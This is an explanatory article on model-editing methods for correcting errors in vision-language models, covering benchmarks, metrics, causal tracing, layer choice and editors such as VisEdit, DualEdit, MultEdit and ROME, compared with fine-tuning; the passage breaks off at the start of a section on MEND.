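# Model editing for correcting errors in vision-language models, and how it compares with fine-tuning

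## What does it mean to edit a vision-language model?

Model editing corrects a specific error in a trained model with a small, targeted change that leaves the rest of the model's behaviour as it was. Researchers first developed it for text-only language models. Since 2023 they have also applied it to vision-language models, which take images as well as text and answer in text. The usual alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of good answers, and researchers routinely use it as a baseline in papers on editing.

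A vision-language model may have learned from text that the nadaswaram is a South Indian wind instrument and still give the wrong name for a photograph of one. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to illustrate a common failure. Someone who wants to fix the error writes an edit request, which consists of the photograph, the question "What is this instrument called?" and the answer the model should give from now on, "nadaswaram".

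### From photograph to answer

The photograph passes through three parts of the model before a name comes out. LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, shows the basic path. A vision encoder $g$ (in LLaVA, a pretrained network named CLIP) turns the image $X_v$ into a grid of feature vectors, $Z_v = g(X_v)$. A projector then maps these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. In the first LLaVA the projector was a single matrix:

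$$H_v = W Z_v$$

The resulting vectors $H_v$, called visual tokens, have the same dimension as word vectors, so the third part, the language backbone, can process them in one sequence with the question. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) gives the sizes for LLaVA-1.5, a successor used in many editing experiments. The model resizes the image to 336 by 336 pixels, and the encoder produces one vector for each patch in a 24 by 24 grid. A two-layer network, which replaces the single matrix, then turns these vectors into 576 visual tokens.

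The backbone writes the answer $a$ one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the image, the question $q$ and the tokens already written:

$$p(a \mid X_v, q) = \prod_j p(a_j \mid H_v, q, a_{<j})$$

An edit has to shift these probabilities far enough that the model writes "nadaswaram".

Most current models still have this design, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making them more efficient. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a more elaborate version. Its projector compresses each 2 by 2 block of features into one visual token, and additional projectors feed features from three levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the backbone.

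The model's layout partly determines what an edit can disturb. A question without an image never passes through the projector, as Nikandrou and colleagues point out, so a change confined to the encoder or projector cannot alter text-only answers. A change in the backbone can also affect text-only answers, because visual tokens and words pass through the same layers. The backbone also continues to process the image. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) tracked the share of individual directions in the backbone's internal vectors that respond to particular objects. This share fell towards the middle layers, then rose again in the later layers of Gemma and LLaVA but stayed low in Qwen.

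### Single corrections and general faults

A wrong answer about a picture can have more than one cause. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MC-MKE*, separate misrecognition from what they call misreading. A model that takes a photograph of the footballer Alexis Mac Allister for Lionel Messi has misrecognised it. A model that correctly identifies Messi and then names the wrong club has misread, in their terms: its fault is a wrong fact. They write the knowledge behind an answer as two joined pieces:

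$$(i, e) \times_{e=s} (s, r, o)$$

The first piece, the image-entity binding, links an image $i$ to an entity $e$. The second is a fact in words, with a subject $s$, a relation $r$ and an object $o$, such as (Messi, plays for, Inter Miami).

An edit can correct the final answer by changing the wrong piece of knowledge. For example, a model might mistake a picture of Messi for Mac Allister and therefore answer that the man plays for Liverpool. An edit could make it answer "Inter Miami" by storing the false fact that Mac Allister plays there. The answer would then be right, but the model would still misidentify Messi and would now also be wrong about Mac Allister's club.

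Models also make errors when facts change. Their stored knowledge is static, as *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* (2025) puts it, so a model that correctly names a player's club will be wrong once the player transfers.

For unfamiliar things, a large part of the trouble seems to be binding the image to the object it shows. Nikandrou and colleagues asked encyclopedic questions about cultural objects, with a photograph attached to each question. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 39.7% when the question named the object. The score fell to 24.3% when a phrase such as "this wind instrument" replaced the name and the model had to recognise the object first, although the questions tested the same facts. The low score even with the name given suggests that the model also lacked many of the facts.

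Object hallucination, which means describing objects that are not in the image, differs from the other targets because no single combination of image, question and answer specifies the fault. For example, a model might tend to mention a fork whenever it describes a plate of food. An edit request can supply a caption without the fork for one such picture, but the tendency extends to pictures of meals in general. An editor's success at renaming an instrument is therefore weak evidence that it could correct such a tendency.

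### Scoring an edit

In *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023) applied the scores already used for text to vision-language models. Below, $f_\theta$ is the model before the edit, $f_{\theta'}$ is the model after it, and $(v, q, a^*)$ are the image, question and requested answer. $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over test cases.

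Reliability is the share of edit requests on which the edited model gives the requested answer:

$$\text{Reliability} = \mathbb{E}\;\mathbf{1}[f_{\theta'}(v, q) = a^*]$$

Generality measures whether the correction holds for a rephrased question $q'$ or for another image $v'$ of the same thing:

$$\text{Text generality} = \mathbb{E}\;\mathbf{1}[f_{\theta'}(v, q') = a^*]$$

$$\text{Image generality} = \mathbb{E}\;\mathbf{1}[f_{\theta'}(v', q) = a^*]$$

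Locality compares the model's answers before and after the edit on unrelated inputs, either a question $u$ alone or a question with an unrelated image $w$:

$$\text{Text locality} = \mathbb{E}\;\mathbf{1}[f_{\theta'}(\varnothing, u) = f_\theta(\varnothing, u)]$$

$$\text{Image locality} = \mathbb{E}\;\mathbf{1}[f_{\theta'}(w, u) = f_\theta(w, u)]$$

An invented example shows how the counting works. Before the edit, the model calls the nadaswaram in the photograph an oboe.

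| Score | Test inputs | Answers after the edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The edit photograph with the original question | "Nadaswaram" | 1/1 = 100% |
| Text generality | The edit photograph with two rephrased questions | "Nadaswaram" both times | 2/2 = 100% |
| Image generality | Four photographs of other nadaswarams | "Nadaswaram" twice, "oboe" twice | 2/4 = 50% |
| Text locality | Five unrelated questions without an image | All as before, including "Sydney" for the capital of Australia | 5/5 = 100% |
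| Image locality | Photographs of a bus, a dog, a guitar and a clarinet | The first three as before; the clarinet has become a "nadaswaram" | 3/4 = 75% |

The answer "Sydney" is wrong, but it counts as preserved because the model gave the same wrong answer before the edit. The five scores average 85%, which makes the edit look better than it is, since it fails on half of the other nadaswarams. Image locality also depends heavily on which pictures the tester picks, and would probably have been 100% with a bicycle in place of the clarinet. Nikandrou and colleagues make their test harder by choosing unrelated images and questions that resemble the edit.

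Definitions vary a little between papers. The generality formulas here follow *DualEdit* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which requires the model to give the answer requested in the edit. In the original version by Cheng and colleagues, the answer only has to match the edited model's output for the edit request itself, so a failed edit could still get a perfect generality score. *ReasonEdit* (2026) measures locality on items the model answered correctly before the edit, so an unchanged answer is also correct. Many benchmarks add portability, which is whether the model can use the corrected fact in further inferences.

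### What editing promises, and how fine-tuning differs

Pan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration*, describe editing as a way to correct errors that needs little data and little time and has no negative effects. Nikandrou and colleagues put the last part as an equation. If $k$ is the edited piece of knowledge, then for every other piece $k'$ the model should respond exactly as it did:

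$$\theta_t(k') = \theta_{t-1}(k') \quad \text{for all } k' \neq k$$

As an ideal this is clear enough, though somebody still has to decide where one piece of knowledge stops and the next begins.

The claim that editing is fast is easier to believe. Nikandrou and colleagues allowed at most 30 update steps per edit, while Qwen3-VL was pretrained on more than two trillion tokens, according to the figures in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*. The claim that editing needs little data should be qualified, because some editors are themselves neural networks that must be trained on a collection of example corrections before they can make their first edit.

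Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the desired answers, adjusting the weights to make those answers more probable. Liu and colleagues turned a text-only language model into the LLaVA chatbot this way, using 158,000 examples of instructions about images. They updated the projector and the backbone and kept the encoder frozen. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, because it freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes a model for cybersecurity in Spanish with about 1.05 billion parameters; its LoRA runs trained between 17.8 and 25.8 million parameters, or roughly 2%. Preference fine-tuning uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. A widely used version is direct preference optimisation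 (DPO). Nikandrou and colleagues would give DPO the correct name for the nadaswaram as the preferred answer and the model's own earlier mistake as the rejected one.

Editing differs from fine-tuning more in its purpose than in the size of the change. Fine-tuning ordinarily uses thousands of examples to improve a general skill, and nobody expects all other answers to stay the same. Editing is meant to correct one error, and researchers penalize an editor if other answers change. An editor can change more parameters than fine-tuning does. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the fine-tuning baseline of Nikandrou and colleagues alters one matrix in the last layer, about 25 million parameters, while MEND, an established editor, modifies 75 million.

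### MMEdit, the benchmark of 2023

Cheng and colleagues introduced their scores together with MMEdit, the first benchmark for editing vision-language models. Their opening example of an error is a model that calls a barrier a ladder. They collected 2,093 question-answering cases and 1,000 captioning cases on which BLIP-2, a vision-language model of the time, had done badly. A language model rephrased the questions. Stable Diffusion generated the alternative images from captions, so MMEdit tests image generality on synthetic pictures. They then ran the editors on BLIP-2 (3.8 billion parameters) and MiniGPT-4 (7.3 billion).

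The results for question answering on BLIP-2, in per cent, with reliability counted only where the whole answer matched:

| Method | Reliability | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last language layer | 57.66 | 21.67 | 3.06 |
| Fine-tuning the projector | 60.56 | 100.0 | 8.47 |
| In-context editing (examples in the prompt) | 99.71 | 48.79 | 2.53 |
| SERAC (corrections in a separate memory) | 99.90 | 100.0 | 2.91 |
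| Knowledge Editor (a trained network predicts the weight change) | 85.28 | 90.31 | 52.48 |
| MEND (a trained network transforms the fine-tuning gradient) | 98.51 | 99.94 | 96.65 |

The editing methods were far better at correcting the requested outputs than at preserving answers about other images. SERAC was the most extreme case. It corrected nearly every error and left text-only answers unchanged, but it changed about 97% of answers about unrelated images. Cheng and colleagues attribute these unwanted changes to the lack of any constraint on image locality in SERAC and in-context editing. MEND avoided the problem on BLIP-2 and mostly avoided it on MiniGPT-4, where it preserved 81.08% of answers about unrelated images.

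Some of these numbers have not held up. When Shi and colleagues ran the same tests on BLIP-2, MEND's image locality was 65.15%. Fine-tuning on the vision side gave 24.01% reliability and 88.65% image locality, nearly the opposite of the 2023 results. Different training settings may explain the reversal, but it makes the 2023 fine-tuning results a poor basis for any comparison with editing. SERAC's collapse has held up better. Shi and colleagues measured 0.33%, and *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) also reports a drastic drop.

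Researchers still use MMEdit. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran both halves of it on LLaVA-1.5 in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*. After a single question-answering edit, their editor VICE and the earlier LiveEdit both scored 100% on image locality, with reliability of 100% for VICE and 94.28% for LiveEdit. Damage to unrelated image answers is thus avoidable, at least for one edit on this benchmark. But using a newer model is not enough to prevent it, since in-context editing preserved only 31.7% of such answers when Nikandrou and colleagues tested it on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

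MMEdit also made a first comparison of where to edit. MEND reached 99.4% reliability (measured here as the share of correct tokens) when it changed BLIP-2's language backbone and 65.2% when it changed the Q-Former, which does the projector's job in BLIP-2. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that the last language layer acts directly on the output, while a change on the vision side only alters what the backbone receives. They call the Q-Former the "vision module", but the comparison did not test edits to the vision encoder itself.

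## Where in the model should a correction go?

In *M2Edit*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) edited the vision encoder, the Q-Former and the language backbone of BLIP-2 one at a time, on three kinds of knowledge: what an object is, a fact about the person or thing shown, and what someone in the picture is doing. Editing the backbone alone gave the best results on all three. Its advantage over editing one of the other components was smallest for naming objects and largest for actions.

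Within the backbone there is still a choice of layer, and the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA has 32 of them. Each layer $l$ adds two outputs to the vector $h$ at every token:

$$h^l = h^{l-1} + a^l + m^l$$

The term $a^l$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The term $m^l$ comes from an MLP, a small network that processes each token's vector on its own. Much work on text-only models treats facts as stored in MLP weights, so many editing methods change those weights, which requires choosing a layer.

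### Causal tracing

Causal tracing estimates which layers carry the information behind a particular answer. Meng and colleagues developed it for text-only models and used it to pick the layer that their editor, ROME, changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". It takes three runs of the model:

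1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher saves all the internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but overwrites the vector at one token and one layer with the saved clean one. The later layers then compute as usual.

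The researcher repeats the third run for every token and layer. The score is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$\text{Tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

For instance, if restoring one layer brought "Seattle" back to 0.47, the effect would be 0.469 / 0.922, or about 0.51. Restoring a single layer often has too small an effect to measure, so researchers usually restore five or ten neighbouring layers together.

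*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that tracing four text-only models showed strong effects at two sites in each. One is at the last token of the subject, mainly in the MLPs of the early to middle layers. The other is at the answer position, mainly in the attention of the upper layers.

### Tracing with a picture in the input

Adding noise to the input to locate where a model stores a fact works poorly when the input includes a picture. The subject of a text prompt usually takes up fewer than five tokens, but LLaVA adds 576 visual tokens to each question. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, added noise to all the visual tokens and to the words that refer to the picture. Even restoring ten layers at once did not recover the answer, presumably because most of the damage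 remained elsewhere.

They therefore replaced words in the question instead of altering the picture. Given a photograph of the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?", they changed "this building" to "Taj Mahal". The question still makes sense, but it can now be answered without the picture, and "Seattle" becomes an unlikely answer. They could then restore clean activations as before.

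In LLaVA, the MLPs of layers 1 to 4 had the largest effect. When the text-only version of the same backbone answered text versions of the same questions, layers 4 to 7 had the largest effect. Restoring one layer was enough to see an effect in LLaVA, while the text-only model needed at least five. Basu and colleagues also found that early layers had the largest effect in a second vision-language model, a multimodal version of Phi-2. But when a question added a condition in words, such as the year of a film by "this director", the effect of those words was spread over early and middle layers and could be detected only with a window of at least six layers.

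Basu and colleagues also measured how much each visual token contributes, through attention, to the last token of the phrase that refers to the picture. The contribution was highest in the first attention layer and came mainly from visual tokens 540 to 576, the end of the sequence. They suggest, but did not test, that these late tokens summarise image information relevant to the question. LLaVA's grid has 24 patches per row, so if the tokens follow the picture row by row, the late ones correspond to roughly the bottom row and a half. That strip would seldom contain the object being asked about, which fits the idea of a summary. Attention in layers 16 and 17 then passes information to the last token of the question, where the model starts its answer.

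This test never corrupts the picture itself, so the trace shows where the model processes the words that refer to the picture but gives little evidence of where it recognises the building. Some of that recognition probably happens in the encoder, before the backbone's first layer.

### Early layers or late ones?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing*, arrived at nearly the opposite region of LLaVA-1.5. The model's final vector is a sum of all the attention and MLP outputs, so they multiplied each output by the matrix that turns final vectors into word scores to measure how much it contributed to the correct word's score. Deep layers contributed more than shallow ones.

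They then added noise to one visual token at a time and recomputed the attention output of the next layer. If $a$ is the output before the noise and $\tilde{a}$ the output after it, the token's contribution is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \cos(\tilde{a}, a)\right)$$

which is 0 when the direction of the output does not change. In the deep layers, the tokens with the highest contributions covered the objects that the question mentioned. Chen and colleagues' hypothesis is that shallow layers gather the question into its last token, and deeper layers then extract the relevant details from the picture.

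The two results conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues' first calculation counts only what a layer adds directly to the output word, so it misses the information an early layer supplies to later layers, which causal tracing would count. But causal tracing has not settled the matter. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) cites tracing work that puts the effects mainly in middle-to-late layers, and therefore restricts edits to the second half of the backbone. The kind of knowledge also seems to matter. In Zhou and colleagues' traces of BLIP-2, knowledge of what things are appeared near the front of the backbone and knowledge of actions towards the back.

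Shi and colleagues add that text tokens and visual tokens need separate treatment. In 1,000 LLaVA-1.5 samples, text tokens received more attention on average than visual tokens, and only a few visual tokens stood out. Attention to the two kinds of token peaked at different layers. After trial edits at different depths, Shi and colleagues chose to edit text tokens at layer 16 and visual tokens at layer 19.

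Reliability differs very little between nearby layers, so "key region" would be a more accurate term than "key layer". On BLIP-2, editing the text tokens at any layer from 16 to 19 gave a reliability between 97.74% and 97.83%. For visual tokens, the range over the same layers was 95.82% to 96.05%.

### Two editors built on these findings

VisEdit, the editor of Chen and colleagues, keeps the model's weights frozen and inserts an adapter, a small trained module, just before the layers that contribute most. It works on the visual tokens only. To make an edit, VisEdit passes the edit request and the requested answer through the model and stores the resulting vectors $E$ at the chosen layer. For a later input with visual tokens $H$, the adapter computes

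$$H' = H + c \odot \text{CrossAttention}(H, E)$$

Cross-attention builds a weighted mixture of the stored vectors for each visual token. A component called the influence mapper compares each token with the last token of the edit question and gives it a factor $c$ between 0 and 1. In a picture of a musician with a nadaswaram, the mapper should give high values to the patches that show the instrument and low values to those that show the face. Without the mapper, image locality on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 94.12% to 83.84%.

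DualEdit, by Shi and colleagues, has one adapter for text tokens and another for visual tokens, at the two layers they selected. A gate compares the last-token vector of a new question with that of the edit request. If their cosine similarity is below a threshold, the original model answers.

These are the scores on the question-answering half of MMEdit, in per cent. VisEdit appears twice because Shi and colleagues ran it again:

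| Model | Editor | Reliability | Text generality | Image generality | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | VisEdit (Chen and colleagues) | 98.83 | 98.63 | 97.90 | 100 | 92.30 |
| BLIP-2 | VisEdit (Shi and colleagues) | 97.34 | 96.62 | 96.96 | 100 | 84.90 |
| BLIP-2 | DualEdit | 98.29 | 97.89 | 98.05 | 100 | 99.89 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VisEdit (Chen and colleagues) | 95.99 | 95.78 | 94.71 | 100 | 94.12 |
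| LLaVA-1.5 | VisEdit (Shi and colleagues) | 95.78 | 94.21 | 94.37 | 100 | 91.11 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | DualEdit | 96.94 | 96.43 | 96.20 | 100 | 99.61 |

VisEdit has perfect text locality because a question without a picture has no visual tokens to change. DualEdit's advantage is mostly in image locality, and the gate provides that advantage. With the same two layers but no gate, its image locality on BLIP-2 was 72.02%.

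For short answers, DualEdit gains little from editing both text and visual tokens instead of just one kind. With the gate on, the five scores averaged 98.48% when Shi and colleagues edited only text tokens, 97.17% when they edited only visual tokens and 98.82% when they edited both. Editing both helped more with captions, where the averages were 88.74% for text tokens only, 96.23% for visual tokens only and 97.97% for both.

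### Separate neurons for words and pictures

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, searched at a finer scale, among individual neurons inside the MLPs. They asked for the same fact in three ways: with text that named the entity, with a picture and a phrase such as "the rabbit in the photo", and with both the picture and the name. For each version, they ranked the neurons by how strongly each one pushed the output towards the target concept.

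In InstructBLIP, a relative of BLIP-2, the top 50 neurons for the text-only question and the top 50 for the picture question had an overlap of 0.018, where 1 means identical sets. For the top 1,000, the overlap was 0.022. Adding the name to the picture question changed the neurons little, with an overlap of about 0.93 with the picture-only set. LLaVA also had little overlap between text and picture neurons, while in Qwen-VL the overlap was around 0.3.

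Fu and colleagues use this separation to explain why a correction made with a picture can disappear when the question is asked in text alone. After edits to InstructBLIP with FiNE, which changes selected neurons, the model gave the new answer to 86.46% of questions with a picture and 68.33% of text-only ones. With SERAC, the figures were 99.63% and 28.10%. The SERAC result is poor evidence about neurons, however, because SERAC leaves the original model's neurons unchanged and uses a classifier to decide when a stored correction applies.

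Their own editor, DECODE, adds learned offsets to the output weights of the text neurons and the picture neurons in two separate stages. On InstructBLIP, this raised reliability on text-only questions to 96.27%, and reliability on questions with a picture was 91.69%. On LLaVA, there was less room for improvement on text-only questions because FiNE already reached 92.74%. DECODE reached 94.49% on those questions but did worse than FiNE on questions with a picture (91.05% against 97.01%). DECODE also trains on a text-only version of the question, which could account for some of its gains regardless of which neurons it picks.

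Another result casts doubt on whether the two groups of neurons work independently. When Fu and colleagues edited InstructBLIP's picture neurons first, text-only reliability was already 86.72% before they edited the text neurons. Ordinary fine-tuning also carried over almost completely, with 98.24% on text-only questions, but it badly damaged unrelated answers. So an edit can affect answers to text-only questions even when the top-ranked picture and text neurons barely overlap.

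Fu and colleagues describe two ways in which DECODE fails:

- **It edits a word instead of a fact.** One edit concerned the common yellowthroat, a bird that belongs to the New World warblers. The text neuron that DECODE selected responded mainly to words beginning with "War", such as "war" and "Ward". Changing it altered how the model handled that string of letters, so the edit did not hold up when the question was reworded.
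- **It picks the wrong neurons for the picture.** If the model cannot tell which bird it is looking at, the top-ranked neurons may respond to generic features. The penalty for disturbing other answers then keeps the changes small, and the model goes on giving the wrong answer with or without the picture.

An example that Fu and colleagues present as a successful localisation looks rather like the second failure. For a question about which country an Angora rabbit comes from, the top picture neuron in InstructBLIP was associated with "golf" and "hole".

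### Does finding the information show where to edit?

All of this work assumes to some degree that if a model uses information at some layer, that layer is a good place to change it. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption directly on text-only models. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already got right, traced each one, and then edited it at several different layers with ROME. They traced many facts to layers well outside the range that editing methods normally change, including layers 16 to 20.

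Some layers are better to edit than others, but tracing a particular fact gave almost no indication of which ones. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13).

ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editors, including constrained fine-tuning, and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. Its clearest contribution, about 3%, was in an artificial task that resembled tracing, where the edit had to make the model answer correctly despite a noisy subject.

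Their explanation is that information builds up gradually over the layers, so a strong edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They concede that this is puzzling, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones.

Later work on text-only models has mostly supported the negative result. In one example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris trace to layers 12, 16 and 20. This is only one fact, but it is not obvious which of the three layers a single-layer edit should change.

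In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located in a model. They edited 16 of the 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) in Alpaca-7B, a text-only model, to make it more truthful. With a simple editing method, editing heads that seemed connected with truthfulness worked much better than editing random ones. When Wang and Veitch optimised the edits, random heads often worked just as well. Among 24 heads picked at random, they found five that, when edited alone, each worked as well as training across the whole model. Choosing a good location may therefore matter most when the editing method is weak.

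In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues make the best case for localisation. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide, because edits based on it often did no better than updating the entire model. They instead looked for the layers where a model first retrieves a fact. For facts about athletes, these are the layers where a simple classifier suddenly becomes able to predict the athlete's sport from the model's internal vectors.

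Edits to these retrieval layers lasted better in Gemma and Llama models. Guo and colleagues retrained edited models on half of the original facts and checked whether the other half came back. Up to 63% of the old information returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the retrieval layers. Their explanation is that causal tracing favours the layers that put a retrieved fact into words, so an edit there can leave the old fact intact. On this evidence, the choice of layers has little effect on whether an edit works at first but strongly affects whether the old answer can return.

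The evidence for vision-language models consists mainly of averages over layers. Basu and colleagues edited LLaVA with their own method, MultEdit, which rewrites one MLP matrix. Editing layer 2 worked best. On about 450 questions that LLaVA had got wrong, the average probability of the correct answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82. Edits to early layers worked better than edits to middle and late layers, as the team's tracing would predict, but the middle and late edits also had a substantial effect.

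VisEdit tolerates an even wider range of locations. Chen and colleagues moved its adapter through BLIP-2 and got these results, in per cent:

| Layer | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 95.10 | 95.16 | 96.36 | 97.69 | 98.83 | 97.54 | 86.22 |
| Image locality | 84.51 | 86.51 | 85.83 | 92.20 | 92.30 | 88.63 | 85.98 |

The adapter worked best at layer 19, as the attribution analysis had suggested. But its reliability was less than four points lower at layer 0, and it did clearly worse only near the end of the backbone. DualEdit without its gate is more sensitive to the choice of layer. With adapters at layers 1 and 2, it still made 93.50% of the requested corrections on BLIP-2, but its image locality was 31.32%, compared with 72.02% at the selected layers. The choice of layer seems to affect an edit's side effects more than its success, except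 very late in the model.

The best layer also depends on what the editor changes. MultEdit, which rewrites weights using the vector at a word in the question, works best near the start of the model, while VisEdit, which changes visual tokens, works best past the middle. Choosing a layer therefore requires testing the particular editor, even with a map of where the model uses information.

MLE, the editor of Zhou and colleagues, uses such tests to choose which layers to edit. It sorts training examples into 50 clusters, takes one central example from each, and tries editing different layers of the encoder, the Q-Former and the backbone. For a new request, it edits the combination of layers that worked best for the nearest cluster. When correcting what an object is in BLIP-2, MLE reached 76.2% image generality, against 67.4% for MEND and 58.8% for ROME, which always edits the same layer. But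 MLE edits all three components and ROME only the backbone, so the choice of layers may account for only part of the gain.

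## How do editing methods change an answer?

An editor can correct an error by rewriting a chosen layer's weights or by storing the correction outside the model. If it rewrites the weights, every later input passes through the changed weights, including inputs unrelated to the error. A memory-based editor leaves the weights unchanged and applies a stored correction only when an input resembles a stored case. Unrelated answers then stay exactly the same, provided that the editor correctly identifies which inputs are unrelated.

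### Writing a fact into a matrix

An MLP consists mainly of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix expands a token's vector, and the second, $W$, turns the result into the MLP's output. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat $W$ as a memory. Its input vector $k$ is a key, which might represent the Space Needle, and its output $v = Wk$ is the value stored under that key. A matrix uses the same numbers for every key, rather than a separate row for each fact, so changing the value for one key can change the values for others.

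MultEdit, the editor that Basu and colleagues built for vision-language models, makes a correction in three steps:

1. It runs the model on the picture and the question. It records the key $k$ at the last token of the phrase that refers to the picture, such as "this building".
2. It replaces the output of $W$ at that token with an adjustable vector $z$. Gradient descent then changes $z$ until the model gives the requested answer a high probability. The weights stay fixed during this step.
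3. It calculates a new $W$ that maps $k$ to $z$ and stays close to the old matrix $W_0$.

The third step minimises

$$\|Wk - z\|^2 + \lambda \|W - W_0\|^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for changing the matrix. At the minimum the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$(Wk - z)k^\top + \lambda (W - W_0) = 0$$

Solving for $W$ gives the closed form that Basu and colleagues use:

$$W = (\lambda W_0 + z k^\top)(\lambda I + k k^\top)^{-1}$$

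The same solution is easier to read as the old matrix plus a change:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{(z - W_0 k)\,k^\top}{\lambda + k^\top k}$$

The vector $z - W_0k$ is the gap between the value the model should return and the one it returns now. Basu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01, so for a key of length 1 the edit closes about 99% of the gap. The calculation doesn't require a graphics card.

A two-dimensional example shows what else the change affects. Let $W_0$ be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The key to edit is $k = (1, 0)$, the new value is $z = (0, 1)$, and $\lambda$ is small enough to ignore. Then

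$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Input | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), at right angles to it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6), similar to it | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |

For any other key $k'$, the edit changes the output by $(z - W_0k)$ times the dot product $k^\top k'$, divided by $\lambda + k^\top k$. Locality therefore depends on how similar the keys are. If the model represents two things with similar keys, an edit to the output for one can change the output for the other, even if a person would never confuse them.

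In *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026) compared the internal vectors of 4,000 image-text pairs in three medical models. The average cosine similarity was about 0.8, the same as between (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) in the example. These vectors represented whole inputs, so the figure does not apply directly to the keys of a particular MLP. But if those keys are as similar to each other, a plain update of this kind would also substantially change the MLP's output for many other inputs.

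ROME, the text-only editor of Meng and colleagues, has some protection against this. It also maps the key to its new value, but it chooses the change that least disturbs the values of other keys. For this it uses a matrix $C = KK^\top$, which summarises the keys $K$ that the model produces on a sample of Wikipedia text:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{(z - W_0 k)(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

Suppose that in the sample the direction (0.8, 0.6) has ten times the weight of the perpendicular direction. In the example above, ROME would then move (0.8, 0.6) only to about (0.61, 0.79), much closer to where it started. But (0, 1), which the simpler update left unchanged, would move to about (1.02, −0.02). ROME shifts the damage from common inputs to rare ones. In a vision-language model, a sample of Wikipedia text would not show which keys are common when the input includes a picture. MultEdit does not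 use $C$, and its penalty applies equally in all directions.

ROME includes two more safeguards that MultEdit omits. It averages the key over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name, so the edit depends less on any one context. When it searches for the new value, it penalises changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", which helps preserve the subject's other properties.

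MultEdit nevertheless did well in tests by Basu and colleagues, who developed it. On questions that LLaVA had got wrong, editing raised the probability of the correct answer to 0.82. The probability was 0.76 when they rephrased the question, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. MultEdit did better than two kinds of fine-tuning on all three measures. On questions about little-known landmarks, the probabilities were 0.83 for the original wording and 0.79 for rephrasings, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.4%.

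These tests would seldom reveal whether an edit that places one building in Seattle also places another building there, because the unrelated questions came from a general-knowledge set and a set about film directors. The worked example makes this the most worrying case, because MultEdit takes its key from the words "this building" at layer 2. The keys for two different buildings therefore differ only to the extent that the first layers have already mixed in information from the picture.

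### MEND: training a network to make the change

Ordinary fine-tuning produces weight changes of a similar form. For one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is a product of two vectors:

$$\nabla_W L = \delta u^\top$$

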